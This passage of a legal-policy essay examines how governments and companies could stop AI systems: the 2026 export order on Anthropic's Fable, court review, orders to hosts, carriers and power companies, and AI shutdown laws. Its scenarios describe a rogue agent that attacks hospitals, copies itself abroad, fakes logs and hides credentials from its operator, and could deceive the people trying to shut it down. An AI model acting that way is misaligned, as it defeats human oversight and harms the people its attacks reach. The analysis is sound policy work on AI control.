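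The strength of the government's case depends mainly on whether Fable gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison suggests that it did not, but Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the government has not published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global (2026)).

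Anthropic still trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

OpenAI avoided an order by cooperating. It limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June at the government's request, then released it publicly on 9 July. A company that agrees to such a request has no order to challenge in court. Perez attributes the government's leverage in that case to voluntary testing agreements.

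### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department did not publish the order or publicly explain its legal basis, and in October Perez still called that basis unstated. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter cites a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology, and a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

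Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The method has a clear legal basis, since the 2018 Act mentions informing a person that a licence is required. Applying it to people who type questions into a chatbot is much harder to justify. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

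The department could argue that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the regulations do not treat it as an export to show a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from that version.

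The order's reach is also a problem, because the regulation covers military intelligence users from listed countries, while the letter covered a Canadian programmer as well as a Russian spy. On 18 June four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence, the criteria for lifting the order, and whether he had followed the Act's requirements for consultation and public notice. Kessler later testified that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that such letters did not require it. Three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic, calling the government's authority plausible and the facts unclear (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

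### What a judge could have examined

People who challenge a federal agency usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from those review provisions, so a judge could not have used them to review whether the department had good enough reasons for thinking Fable dangerous.

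A challenger can still argue that an agency had no power to act, but courts set a very high bar. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, argued that the Commerce Department could not put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. In 2022, two years after the listing, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because any legal error was not clear enough. In 2025 the Supreme Court described this kind of claim, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, as essentially a "Hail Mary pass", and said the agency must have violated a specific prohibition in a statute.

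A challenger could therefore lose even if using Fable over the internet is not an export, because the Act does not specifically forbid treating it as one. The users of Tornado Cash had an easier task, because the emergency statute behind those sanctions has no such exemption from ordinary review.

Constitutional claims are harder for Congress to exclude from court review. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a dismissed CIA employee could bring them even though the law barred ordinary review of the dismissal. Anthropic could have argued that the government took away its business without a fair procedure. The government would have answered that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, which the Supreme Court has accepted since 1904. That answer is weaker for Anthropic's employees in California and for the American customers who also lost access. Anthropic or its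 users could also have raised the First Amendment, since the models produce text that people want to read.

A plaintiff also needs standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Anthropic plainly had standing but did not sue. The only customer known to have sued was Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, which filed on 23 June. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reported that the order had cut off Legion's developers in Canada. The order directly covered these developers as foreign nationals, so Legion had a good claim to standing based on their loss of access. The government could have argued that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic decided to disconnect everyone. But courts accept an injury that results from a third party's predictable reaction, and Anthropic's reaction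 was easy to predict because it was threatened with penalties and had no nationality check available.

Legion argued in its complaint that the order exceeded the 2018 Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)), and asked the judge to "vacate and set aside" the order. That is the language of ordinary review, so the government would probably have raised the exemption as its first defence.

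### National security and secret evidence

Judges tend to defer to the government's predictions about national security. When the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok in January 2025, it gave substantial weight to official judgments about what China might do. The government also filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the court did not rely on it.

Judicial deference to national security claims has limits. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin called the empty invocation of national security "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Dent (2026), *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But she had more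 than five months and a full record, and she applied the ordinary review that the export statute excludes.

Someone fighting an order based on secret evidence may not know what to disprove. In June Anthropic received only an oral description of the bypass and had to guess which report it came from. *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) suggests that a court might have required more. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the appeals court in Washington held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. On that reasoning, Anthropic should have been able to show officials its test of eight other models before the order became final. However, the court ruled 21 months after the president's order and did not question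 his judgment of the danger.

### Cases that end when the government gives in

Legion dropped its suit days after the controls ended (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). No court ruled on the order. If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide.

The argument that a case is moot often succeeds in export cases. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (D.C. Cir. 2007), the State Department ended its policy of refusing export licences to an arms company while the company's appeal was pending. The court dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023), a dispute over files for printing guns, the government raised mootness in 2021,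 after a hearing on an injunction but before the judge ruled on it.

Mootness has two main exceptions. A defendant who voluntarily stops the challenged conduct must show that it is not reasonably likely to recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his case over the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it, because officials had promised only not to relist him based on current information. A court can also hear a dispute that ends too quickly for the court to decide it and is likely to happen again to the same plaintiff.

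Legion or Anthropic could have made a fair case under either exception. The order lasted 18 days, which is too short to complete almost any lawsuit. At the pace of Lin's first injunction, a suit filed on the evening of 12 June would have produced an interim ruling on 29 June, one day before Lutnick withdrew the order. Kessler also told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to issue such an order again. But a plaintiff would have had to pay lawyers to argue the point after the order no longer affected it, and Anthropic by then had a cooperation agreement to protect.

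### When the hearing may come afterwards

American courts have long allowed officials to act before a hearing if delay is dangerous. The leading case is *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a refrigerated warehouse were rotten and demanded them for destruction. The warehouse company objected that the poultry would keep for three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the legislature could decide whether to require a hearing first. The owner could later sue the people who destroyed the food, and the inspectors' opinion that it was rotten would not bind the court.

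The Supreme Court applied the same principle to mining in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). Federal inspectors had to order a surface mine to stop immediately if it put the public in imminent danger or threatened serious environmental harm. The court accepted that inspectors would sometimes be wrong, as in any regulatory programme, and relied on the safeguards that followed an order. The operator could ask for temporary relief and was entitled to an answer within five days, the order lapsed after 30 days unless there was a hearing at or near the mine, and a court could review the result.

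Under the two cases, officials could probably stop an AI system before a hearing without violating the Constitution, if the danger was real and a prompt hearing followed. The June order was weakest on the prompt hearing. It had no expiry date, and there was no deadline for a hearing. The Commerce Department's rules let affected companies appeal to the under secretary, Kessler, but set no fixed deadline for his answer. He would have been ruling on a letter signed by his own superior.

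The chance to sue afterwards also offers less protection than it did in 1908. Federal officials now have broad immunity from personal claims, and the government can be sued for money only where it has agreed to be. Customers have little recourse against Anthropic either. Its standard terms, quoted in an article on Mondaq, let it suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the customer's losses.

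### The drilling moratorium and the 737 MAX

After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven people and causing a huge oil spill, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months, stopping work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued in June. Like Legion, it was not the company the government ordered to stop.

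Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, about two weeks after the suit began. He thought the government had not explained why one rig's failure made every deepwater rig an imminent danger. This is the question that a judge could not have asked about Fable under ordinary review, although the dispute was similar. (Does one bypass make a model dangerous if other models can do the same thing?)

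Salazar issued a new suspension on 12 July, with more detailed reasons and a somewhat different scope. It kept most of the same rigs idle until October, so drilling did not resume despite Hornbeck's win in court. In the meantime, Diamond Offshore sent two of its rigs to Africa. Feldman held the government in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had covered only the first order.

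The ruling made the government give better reasons, which has some value, but an official determined to keep a system switched off can usually write a second order faster than a court can review it.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX went better, with little court involvement. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On 12 March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration said it saw no basis for grounding the planes. It grounded them the next day, citing physical evidence from the Ethiopian crash site and refined satellite data that suggested the two flights had behaved alike. The order took effect at once, and airlines had 60 days to ask an appeals court to review it.

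The first order did not list conditions for return. The agency worked those out over the next 20 months and published a draft for public comment in August 2020. When it lifted the grounding that November, each aircraft needed new flight control software, rewiring and a sensor test before carrying passengers, and airlines needed approved pilot training. The conditions were public, but in 2023 an appeals court let the agency withhold some supporting technical documents from a passengers' group because Boeing had supplied them in confidence.

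Perez points out that Fable's return also happened in stages and depended on evidence, a process that most laws on stopping AI don't provide for. But Anthropic and the government agreed on the conditions privately, so another developer can't tell what would get its own model back online. The 20-month grounding was also costly, and its conditions were easier to write because engineers had found a specific fault.

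### An hour against fourteen days

The agent in the test case can copy itself abroad within an hour. The fastest courts described so far needed about a day.

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| The agent copies itself abroad | 1 hour |
| Emergency hearing | Several hours at best |
| Restraining order without notice | About 1 day, as in Coreflood |
| Expiry of that order, unless the judge extends it | 14 days later |
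| Preliminary injunction | 17 days, in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon |
| Appeals court's decision on whether to suspend an order | 28 days, in Anthropic's other suit |
| Appeals court's main ruling | More than 6 months, in the same suit |

A 14-day restraining order works well for a company's shares or a frozen bank account. The agent needs one of the 336 hours.

Even a same-day hearing can come too late to stop a government action. Early on Saturday 15 March 2025, lawyers sued in Washington to stop the government from sending Venezuelan detainees to a prison in El Salvador. Judge James Boasberg issued a first order that morning and held a hearing at 5 p.m. Two planes took off before the hearing ended. He told the government to bring the detainees back, but the planes continued, and the men stayed in the prison for about four months. The Supreme Court later set his order aside because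 the detainees had sued in the wrong place.

Boasberg at least knew which officials to direct his order to. In the test case, a judge who rules that evening can still bind the host, but has nobody to direct an order to about the copy abroad.

### After the attack is over

A ruling that arrives weeks later can't restore patient records that the agent corrupted if there was no backup, or reverse a hospital's cancellation of an operation. It can still settle whether the police were entitled to disconnect the server, so the next police force will know before it acts. That guidance is probably the most valuable thing a late ruling provides, and it is lost if the case becomes moot.

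Damages are less reliable. The hospitals could win them from the renter if anyone finds him, and the host's other customers would have to find someone to sue who isn't immune. The prospect of paying damages may make a company like the developer in the takeover variant more careful with its next agent, but it is unlikely to worry a renter who expects to stay anonymous.

The court has more influence over the restart, because the agent is still off. A judge can require the rightful owner to fix the fault, give the hospitals a way to report new attacks, and let an independent expert test the agent before it runs again.

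### Wrongful stops

The same delay hurts the owner of a harmless system that officials stop by mistake. Legion claimed in its complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact". The loss was real, and no ruling in July or later could have restored the lost time, though Legion had every reason to exaggerate and 18 days is a short time for most businesses. Defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems also went at least two weeks without it, and nobody has measured what they missed.

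In the test case, a wrongful stop could do more harm than interrupting business. If the server also monitored a clinic's patients, a hearing the next morning would come too late for a patient whose alarm had failed overnight.

Neither side can count on a court to repair its loss, so whether to wait for a hearing has to depend on which mistake would be worse and which would be easier to reverse. An attack on several hospitals, visible in their logs, justifies disconnecting the server before a hearing. A reported weakness in a model that has not yet hurt anyone is a closer case, and officials who had been negotiating with Anthropic for hours could probably have waited a weekend for a judge to review the order.

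In either case the stop should be reversible. *Cold Storage* allowed inspectors to destroy food that would have kept for months, and a legislature could in principle let officials delete an agent on the same terms, but there is much less reason to, since a disconnected copy costs almost nothing to keep. Time limits like those in *Hodel* would require officials to justify the stop within days or let the server back online. Congress would have to write such limits into any law on stopping AI systems, and the export control statute that Lutnick used has none.

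## Orders to hosts, networks and power companies

An AI agent that nobody admits to running still needs a server, an internet connection and electricity. The companies that supply these have known addresses, and many have staff on duty all night, so hospitals or the police can often reach them within an hour even if they never find the controller. American law makes it fairly easy for a host to disconnect one customer, but gives officials almost no quick way to make a power company disconnect a data centre.

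*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), written for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently cut the power to an escaped AI system both lawfully and quickly. If private firms won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is a court order, with the electricity grid as a weak fallback.

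### Six steps, ending with a power cut

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
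| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised |
| 5. Force networks to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, the data centre | Officials must reach many firms, one missed path is enough, and the law is ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | Power company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

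Officials would consider a power cut only after the earlier steps had failed. Those steps might fail because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because the agent had turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or because people did not agree in time that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could cause any of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so several could happen together. An agent that could do this might also be able to mislead the power company.

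They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. They expect that officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe.

### An agent in a rented data centre

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, which houses many customers' computers. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of its access. It also gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing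 wrong.

Unlike the renter in the test case, this firm is known and could consent to a shutdown. A phone call from a victim might persuade it, but the firm would probably check its own logs first and conclude that the caller was mistaken. The data centre operator would then have to choose between a stranger's evidence and a paying customer's denial. A judge could order the firm and the operator to disconnect the machines, but the victims would need a day or so to get the order.

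### What a host may do without an order

Some hosts' contracts let them suspend dangerous customers. For example, the standard agreement of Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, lets it suspend an account immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone else. Hosts wrote these clauses mainly for ordinary abuse such as spam and malware, and routinely use them against hacked or malicious servers, but the same wording covers an AI agent that attacks hospitals.

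The clause permits a suspension but doesn't require one. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when an escalator trapped a man and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. Anyone there had authority to stop the escalator, and the button's purpose was obvious. A host with an unverified complaint about a paying customer has more reason to hesitate than those riders did.

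Cloud contracts usually limit what a suspended customer can recover, which gives some protection to a host that acts on a mistaken complaint. But a contract doesn't bind outsiders, such as a patient whose monitoring ran on the server, or the buyer in the takeover variant if only the developer had an account with the host. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act also protects online services that restrict objectionable material in good faith. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied it to the security firm Kaspersky, whose software had blocked another company's program. A host could try the same defence, but it is uncertain whether a court would treat an AI agent as objectionable material.

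Congress has addressed this problem more clearly for copyright. A host that removes material in good faith after a copyright complaint is generally not liable for the removal. To keep that protection, it must tell the customer and, if the customer objects, normally restore the material within 14 business days unless the complainant sues. A similar rule for dangerous agents would make hosts less hesitant to act, but no one should restart an agent that attacks hospitals just because the deadline has passed.

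The complaint could also be a trick. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent forged emergency requests from hacked police email accounts. Someone could use the same method to have a competitor's server switched off. The host can reduce the risk by calling the hospital back on a published number and checking whether the server is sending traffic to hospitals.

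A careful host can usually avoid harming its other customers. Many rented servers are virtual machines, which software creates by dividing one physical computer into several separate ones, and the host can suspend one and leave the rest running. Seizing hardware is less precise. In June 2011 FBI agents investigating one customer of a Swiss hosting company, DigitalOne, took three racks of equipment from a data centre in Virginia. The company's chief executive said the racks had served dozens of customers, and several unrelated websites went offline.

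### Court orders that bind a host

If the host refuses to act, the hospitals can rely on an injunction against the unknown renter, as the record companies did against Cloudflare. Under the federal rules, an injunction also binds anyone "in active concert or participation" with the defendant who has actual notice of it. A federal appeals court read that phrase narrowly in *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), where a family had won an injunction over defamatory posts and asked the website hosting them to take them down. The court refused to enforce the injunction against the website's operators because they had done nothing since it was issued to help the people who wrote the posts, and leaving the posts up wasn't enough.

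A host that keeps supplying computing power to an attacking agent does more than leave an old post online, so the Cloudflare ruling seems the better guide. The hospitals could avoid the argument by naming the host as a defendant, but they would then need a legal claim against it.

Prosecutors can use the All Writs Act, a law from 1789 that lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled, because the company was closely connected to the matter, the burden was small and the FBI couldn't do the job without its help. An order to disconnect one server looks similar. In 2016, the government tried to make Apple write new software to unlock a dead gunman's phone. Apple objected that this burden was far greater, and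 the government dropped the case after finding another way in. The Act doesn't itself give a judge authority over the server, so prosecutors would still need something for the order to support, such as a warrant.

An order against a supplier can also affect many customers who have done nothing wrong. In June 2014 a federal court, after hearing only from Microsoft, let it take control of 22 internet domains belonging to No-IP, whose service criminals were using to direct malware. Microsoft meant to block only the malicious addresses, but a technical error cut off legitimate users as well. No-IP estimated that 1.8 million customers lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days. No-IP would probably have pointed out the risk to legitimate users if the judge had heard from it first.

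### Networks

Carriers can also isolate a host that won't cooperate. In November 2008, *Washington Post* reporter Brian Krebs sent evidence about McColo, a Californian host that served several large botnets, to the two companies that connected it to the internet. They cut it off, and spam worldwide fell by at least half. A few days later McColo briefly got back online through a third carrier, and a botnet operator used those hours to send his bots new instructions. This fits the Brown paper's warning that a disconnection can fail if one path is missed.

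The companies that cut off McColo did so voluntarily, but a court has also ordered carriers to cut off a host. In June 2009 the Federal Trade Commission sued Pricewert, a host that it accused of knowingly serving spammers and distributors of malware. A federal judge in California ordered the data centres and carriers that supplied Pricewert to stop. The commission obtained the order under an ordinary consumer protection statute, without notifying Pricewert first. The order is probably the closest precedent for a compelled network disconnection, though officials knew the host's name and had time to prepare the case.

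The President's emergency powers over networks are older and much broader. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close wire communication facilities or take them over. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The President must first proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States, and the power ends no later than six months after the war or threat ends. The President can use similar powers over radio stations after proclaiming any national emergency.

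Franklin Roosevelt used section 706 during the Second World War, but no president is known to have used it to disconnect part of the internet. In 2010 critics called a cybersecurity bill an "internet kill switch", and its Senate sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the President a broader power with fewer controls. Their reading is fair because the text defines wire communication to include the facilities and services that go with it. It is less clear that a rented server counts as a communication facility. Even if it does, a criminal's attack on hospitals is not a threat of war, so the President could use the section only if the evidence pointed to a foreign state.

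The government also has a procedure for shutting down mobile phone service, Standard Operating Procedure 303. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities cut mobile service in several New York road tunnels, fearing that someone could use a phone to set off a bomb. They didn't warn the carriers, and the following year the government and the industry agreed on the procedure. A state's homeland security adviser or the federal Department of Homeland Security decides that a shutdown is needed. A federal coordinating centre then confirms that the request is genuine, asks whether the shutdown is necessary and notifies the carriers. It also handles the restoration of service.

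The public knows little more than that outline. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, requested the procedure in 2012, a year after San Francisco's transit agency cut mobile service in some stations to disrupt a protest. Homeland Security first said it had no such records, then found the document and withheld almost all of it. Judge James Boasberg ordered the department to release it in 2013. The government appealed, arguing that anyone who learned the verification steps could impersonate an official. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit accepted that disclosure could endanger lives and sent the case back to determine whether parts could be released. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

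The government has good reason to keep verification codes secret, as the forged requests to Apple and Meta show, but much less reason to keep secret who may order a shutdown, on what grounds and for how long. It is also unclear whether any statute requires a carrier to comply with a shutdown order.

Under a 2013 California law, a government body normally needs a judge's order before it interrupts phone service for public safety. If lives are in immediate danger, it can act first but must apply to a judge within six hours. The law covers only services that can reach the 911 emergency number, so it wouldn't apply to a web server, but it shows that a legislature can allow an immediate stop and still require a court application the same day.

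### Electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, passed in 1935, lets the Energy Secretary act in an emergency without notice or a hearing, but it may not allow an order to cut off a data centre's power. The emergency can be a shortage of electricity "or other causes", but the section only lists orders for "temporary connections" and for the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of power. The Energy Department has used it since 2025 to keep old coal plants running, and during a winter storm in January 2026 to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centres. Both uses increased the supply of electricity. A government lawyer could argue that an order to deliver power elsewhere also cuts off the data centre, but that argument is risky because the Supreme Court refused to add unlisted powers to the sanctions statute in *Learning Resources*.

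Section 215A, a later addition to the Act, fits better if the agent is attacking the grid itself. The President can declare a grid security emergency, and the Energy Secretary can then order measures to protect the grid for up to 15 days at a time. The section covers only malicious electronic acts and similar threats to the grid, so an attack on hospital records wouldn't qualify.

Texas has the most direct rules on disconnecting large users. A 2025 law, aimed mainly at data centres, requires sites that use at least 75 megawatts and connect to the grid after that year to have equipment that lets the power company cut them off during electricity shortages. Because the law is meant to reduce demand on the grid, a data centre can comply by switching to its own generators, and an AI agent running there would keep running.

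Other places are adopting or considering similar measures for the same reason. In November 2026 Oregon's utility commission approved rules that let Pacific Power cut off data centres first when a heatwave or snowstorm overloads the grid, according to *Oregon buộc trung tâm dữ liệu AI tự trả 100% tiền điện* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. The rules should take effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, recommends that cities reserve the right to shut off a data centre's power in an emergency. It also cites a proposal by state legislators from both parties to make new data centres accept power interruptions if they are on PJM, a grid that serves all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Such rules would give officials a working way to cut a data centre's power, but a power company that used it to stop an AI agent would be acting outside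 the rules' purpose.

State disaster law is a more plausible source of authority. The governor of Texas can commandeer private property during a declared disaster, and the state's definition of a disaster includes a cybersecurity event. A governor could perhaps take over a data centre and have it switched off, although the owner would be entitled to compensation. No governor is known to have tried this, and the staff might reasonably ask for a court's opinion first.

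Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports a more basic problem identified by the Brown paper. The rules for the power grid cover the danger a customer's electrical equipment poses to its neighbours, but not the harm its computers do to people thousands of miles away.

These orders face physical as well as legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including legal and institutional uncertainty. Officials may not know which building the agent is in, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so many small sites can do it. Somani and colleagues had recommended that governments share information on who holds large amounts of computing power. That would help, but it might miss a modest rented server.

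On-site power, another of the five, kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Many sites store enough diesel to run for a day or more. Cutting the grid supply therefore achieves little unless somebody also shuts down the generators. That normally requires physical entry or the help of the operator, who could turn off the servers instead.

A power company can't disconnect a data centre that it doesn't supply, and some planned data centres won't use the grid at all. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site in West Texas. Microsoft and the oil company Chevron are developing another, of about 2 gigawatts, 30 miles away.

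Suddenly disconnecting a large site can also disturb the grid. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost at once. Demand fell by 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to cut generation to keep the system stable. Officials could reduce this risk by warning the grid operator before a disconnection, but this would take more time.

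### Perez's proposal

None of these laws was written to stop an AI system. Perez proposes an emergency power to order the companies whose servers and connections an agent uses to interrupt it. Officials would have to give reasons for each order, which would be short-term but renewable and promptly reviewed. Perez also proposes a duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent wherever someone could halt it, and a right for supervisors and independent evaluators to see the evidence behind a stop.

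Such an authority would help most when a host is reluctant, because the host would be legally required to act. It would also help the police, who would know in advance which form to send and to whom. Congress would have to decide separately whether to protect hosts that obey a mistaken order from liability to their customers. Without that protection, hosts' lawyers would still be cautious.

Short orders work well when somebody will argue against renewal. An unknown renter probably won't appear in court, so an official could renew the order every week without opposition. The Coreflood defendants, similarly, never challenged the government's evidence. The host's other customers may be the only people with a reason to object, and they should have a right to be heard. A judge could also require new evidence of danger for each renewal, since logs from the first night are weak evidence that the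 agent would still attack a month later.

The authority would also cover only companies within the country's reach. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Officials might need separate orders for several hosts at once. Perez expects some stops to fail and wants safeguards ready for when they do. A hospital, for example, could keep offline copies of its records.

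### The test case

In the test case, the hospitals should telephone the host at once and send their logs. The host can compare the times in the logs with the traffic leaving the server. If they match, it can suspend the virtual machine under its terms of service and save a copy, perhaps within minutes. It can also give the renter's payment details to the police, because federal privacy law allows disclosure when a provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

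If the host doesn't answer, the next step is to call its carriers, which can block traffic to and from the server's address. If the host runs a small network with many customers behind one address, the block could take all of them offline. The police would normally apply for a warrant at the same time, and the hospitals could ask a judge for an order binding the host the next day.

Cutting the power would be a mistake. The server running the agent is probably one of thousands in the building, and some of the others may hold hospital records. Backup generators would start within seconds, and the agent could use the time they provide to move elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

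Once the copy is running abroad, the foreign host's contract is more useful than any American order, because most hosts, wherever they are based, prohibit attacks. American carriers can also block the foreign address on their own networks, which protects the hospitals they serve without touching a machine in another country. The agent may switch to new addresses, so the carriers would have to keep updating the block.

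In the takeover variant, the host can treat the buyer's request to delete the agent as a complaint about the attack and suspend the developer's account on the basis of that complaint.

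## AI shutdown laws and bills

American officials who want a host, a carrier or a power company to cut off an AI agent have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for wars, fraud or power shortages. A few governments have made rules specifically for stopping AI systems. Most work through an order to the company that develops, sells or uses the system, so they are weakest when nobody knows which company that is.

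### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez searched forty instruments that govern AI for rules on stopping it. They included laws from the United States, the European Union, China, Korea and Vietnam, as well as international principles, technical standards and AI companies' safety policies. Perez counted a rule as binding if it let an authority order a halt, made a company carry one out, or required developers to build in the ability to halt. The seven instruments with binding rules were the EU's AI Act, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's AI law, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act.

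California's rule is the least like an emergency stop. If a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

The figure of seven out of forty depends on what is included. Thirteen of the forty are very similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or company policies that few people would expect to be binding. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as a Texas rule that lets officials suspend a self-driving vehicle's authorisation. The list also omits Japan's power to disable attack servers, which could be used to stop an AI agent as well as any other program.

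Only the EU act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean acts provide a way to stop a system that is already running. The others provide for suspending a service, cutting off a flow of information or ending a customer's right to use a system. No surveyed instrument in force names an agent's servers, processors or power supply.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats dangerous AI systems much as EU law treats other dangerous products. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale. Under Article 79, if an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it must tell the operator to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator doesn't, the authority itself must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system. Article 82 covers high-risk systems (those used in sensitive areas such as hiring) that comply with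 the Act but are still dangerous. Both powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's list of operators includes providers, importers, distributors and deployers, who use a system in their work. Someone who builds an agent and sets it running is usually both its provider and its deployer, so the renter in the test case would probably count as an operator. But no authority could deliver an order to him, and the list doesn't include a company that only rents out servers.

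The list is more useful when a developer has gone out of business but customers are still using its system, because the authority can order those customers to stop. The list would not help with an agent that runs on its own, without a customer.

The EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems, lets authorities act when a seller cannot be reached or won't cooperate. If there is no other effective way to remove a serious risk, they can order the removal of online content about the product. If that fails, they can require internet companies to restrict access to the website or app that offers it. Because this power doesn't depend on the seller's help, it could work well against an anonymous developer who offers a dangerous agent for download. It doesn't help with the agent attacking the hospitals, because that agent isn't offered to anyone and there is no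 website to block.

In a takeover, the Act can also put the duty to act on the wrong company. Perez points out that a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, assumes the provider's duties. If the buyer had rebranded the agent, the buyer would be the provider, even though the developer's engineers still had the passwords. The developer would owe the buyer information and technical access, but the Act ties those duties mainly to showing that the system meets the rules, and doesn't mention an emergency stop.

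The Act will also require high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar for the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system. No public authority has the right to press it. Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, so the decision rests first with the company that benefits from keeping the system on. A hospital under attack from someone else's system can complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account.

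### Korea and Vietnam

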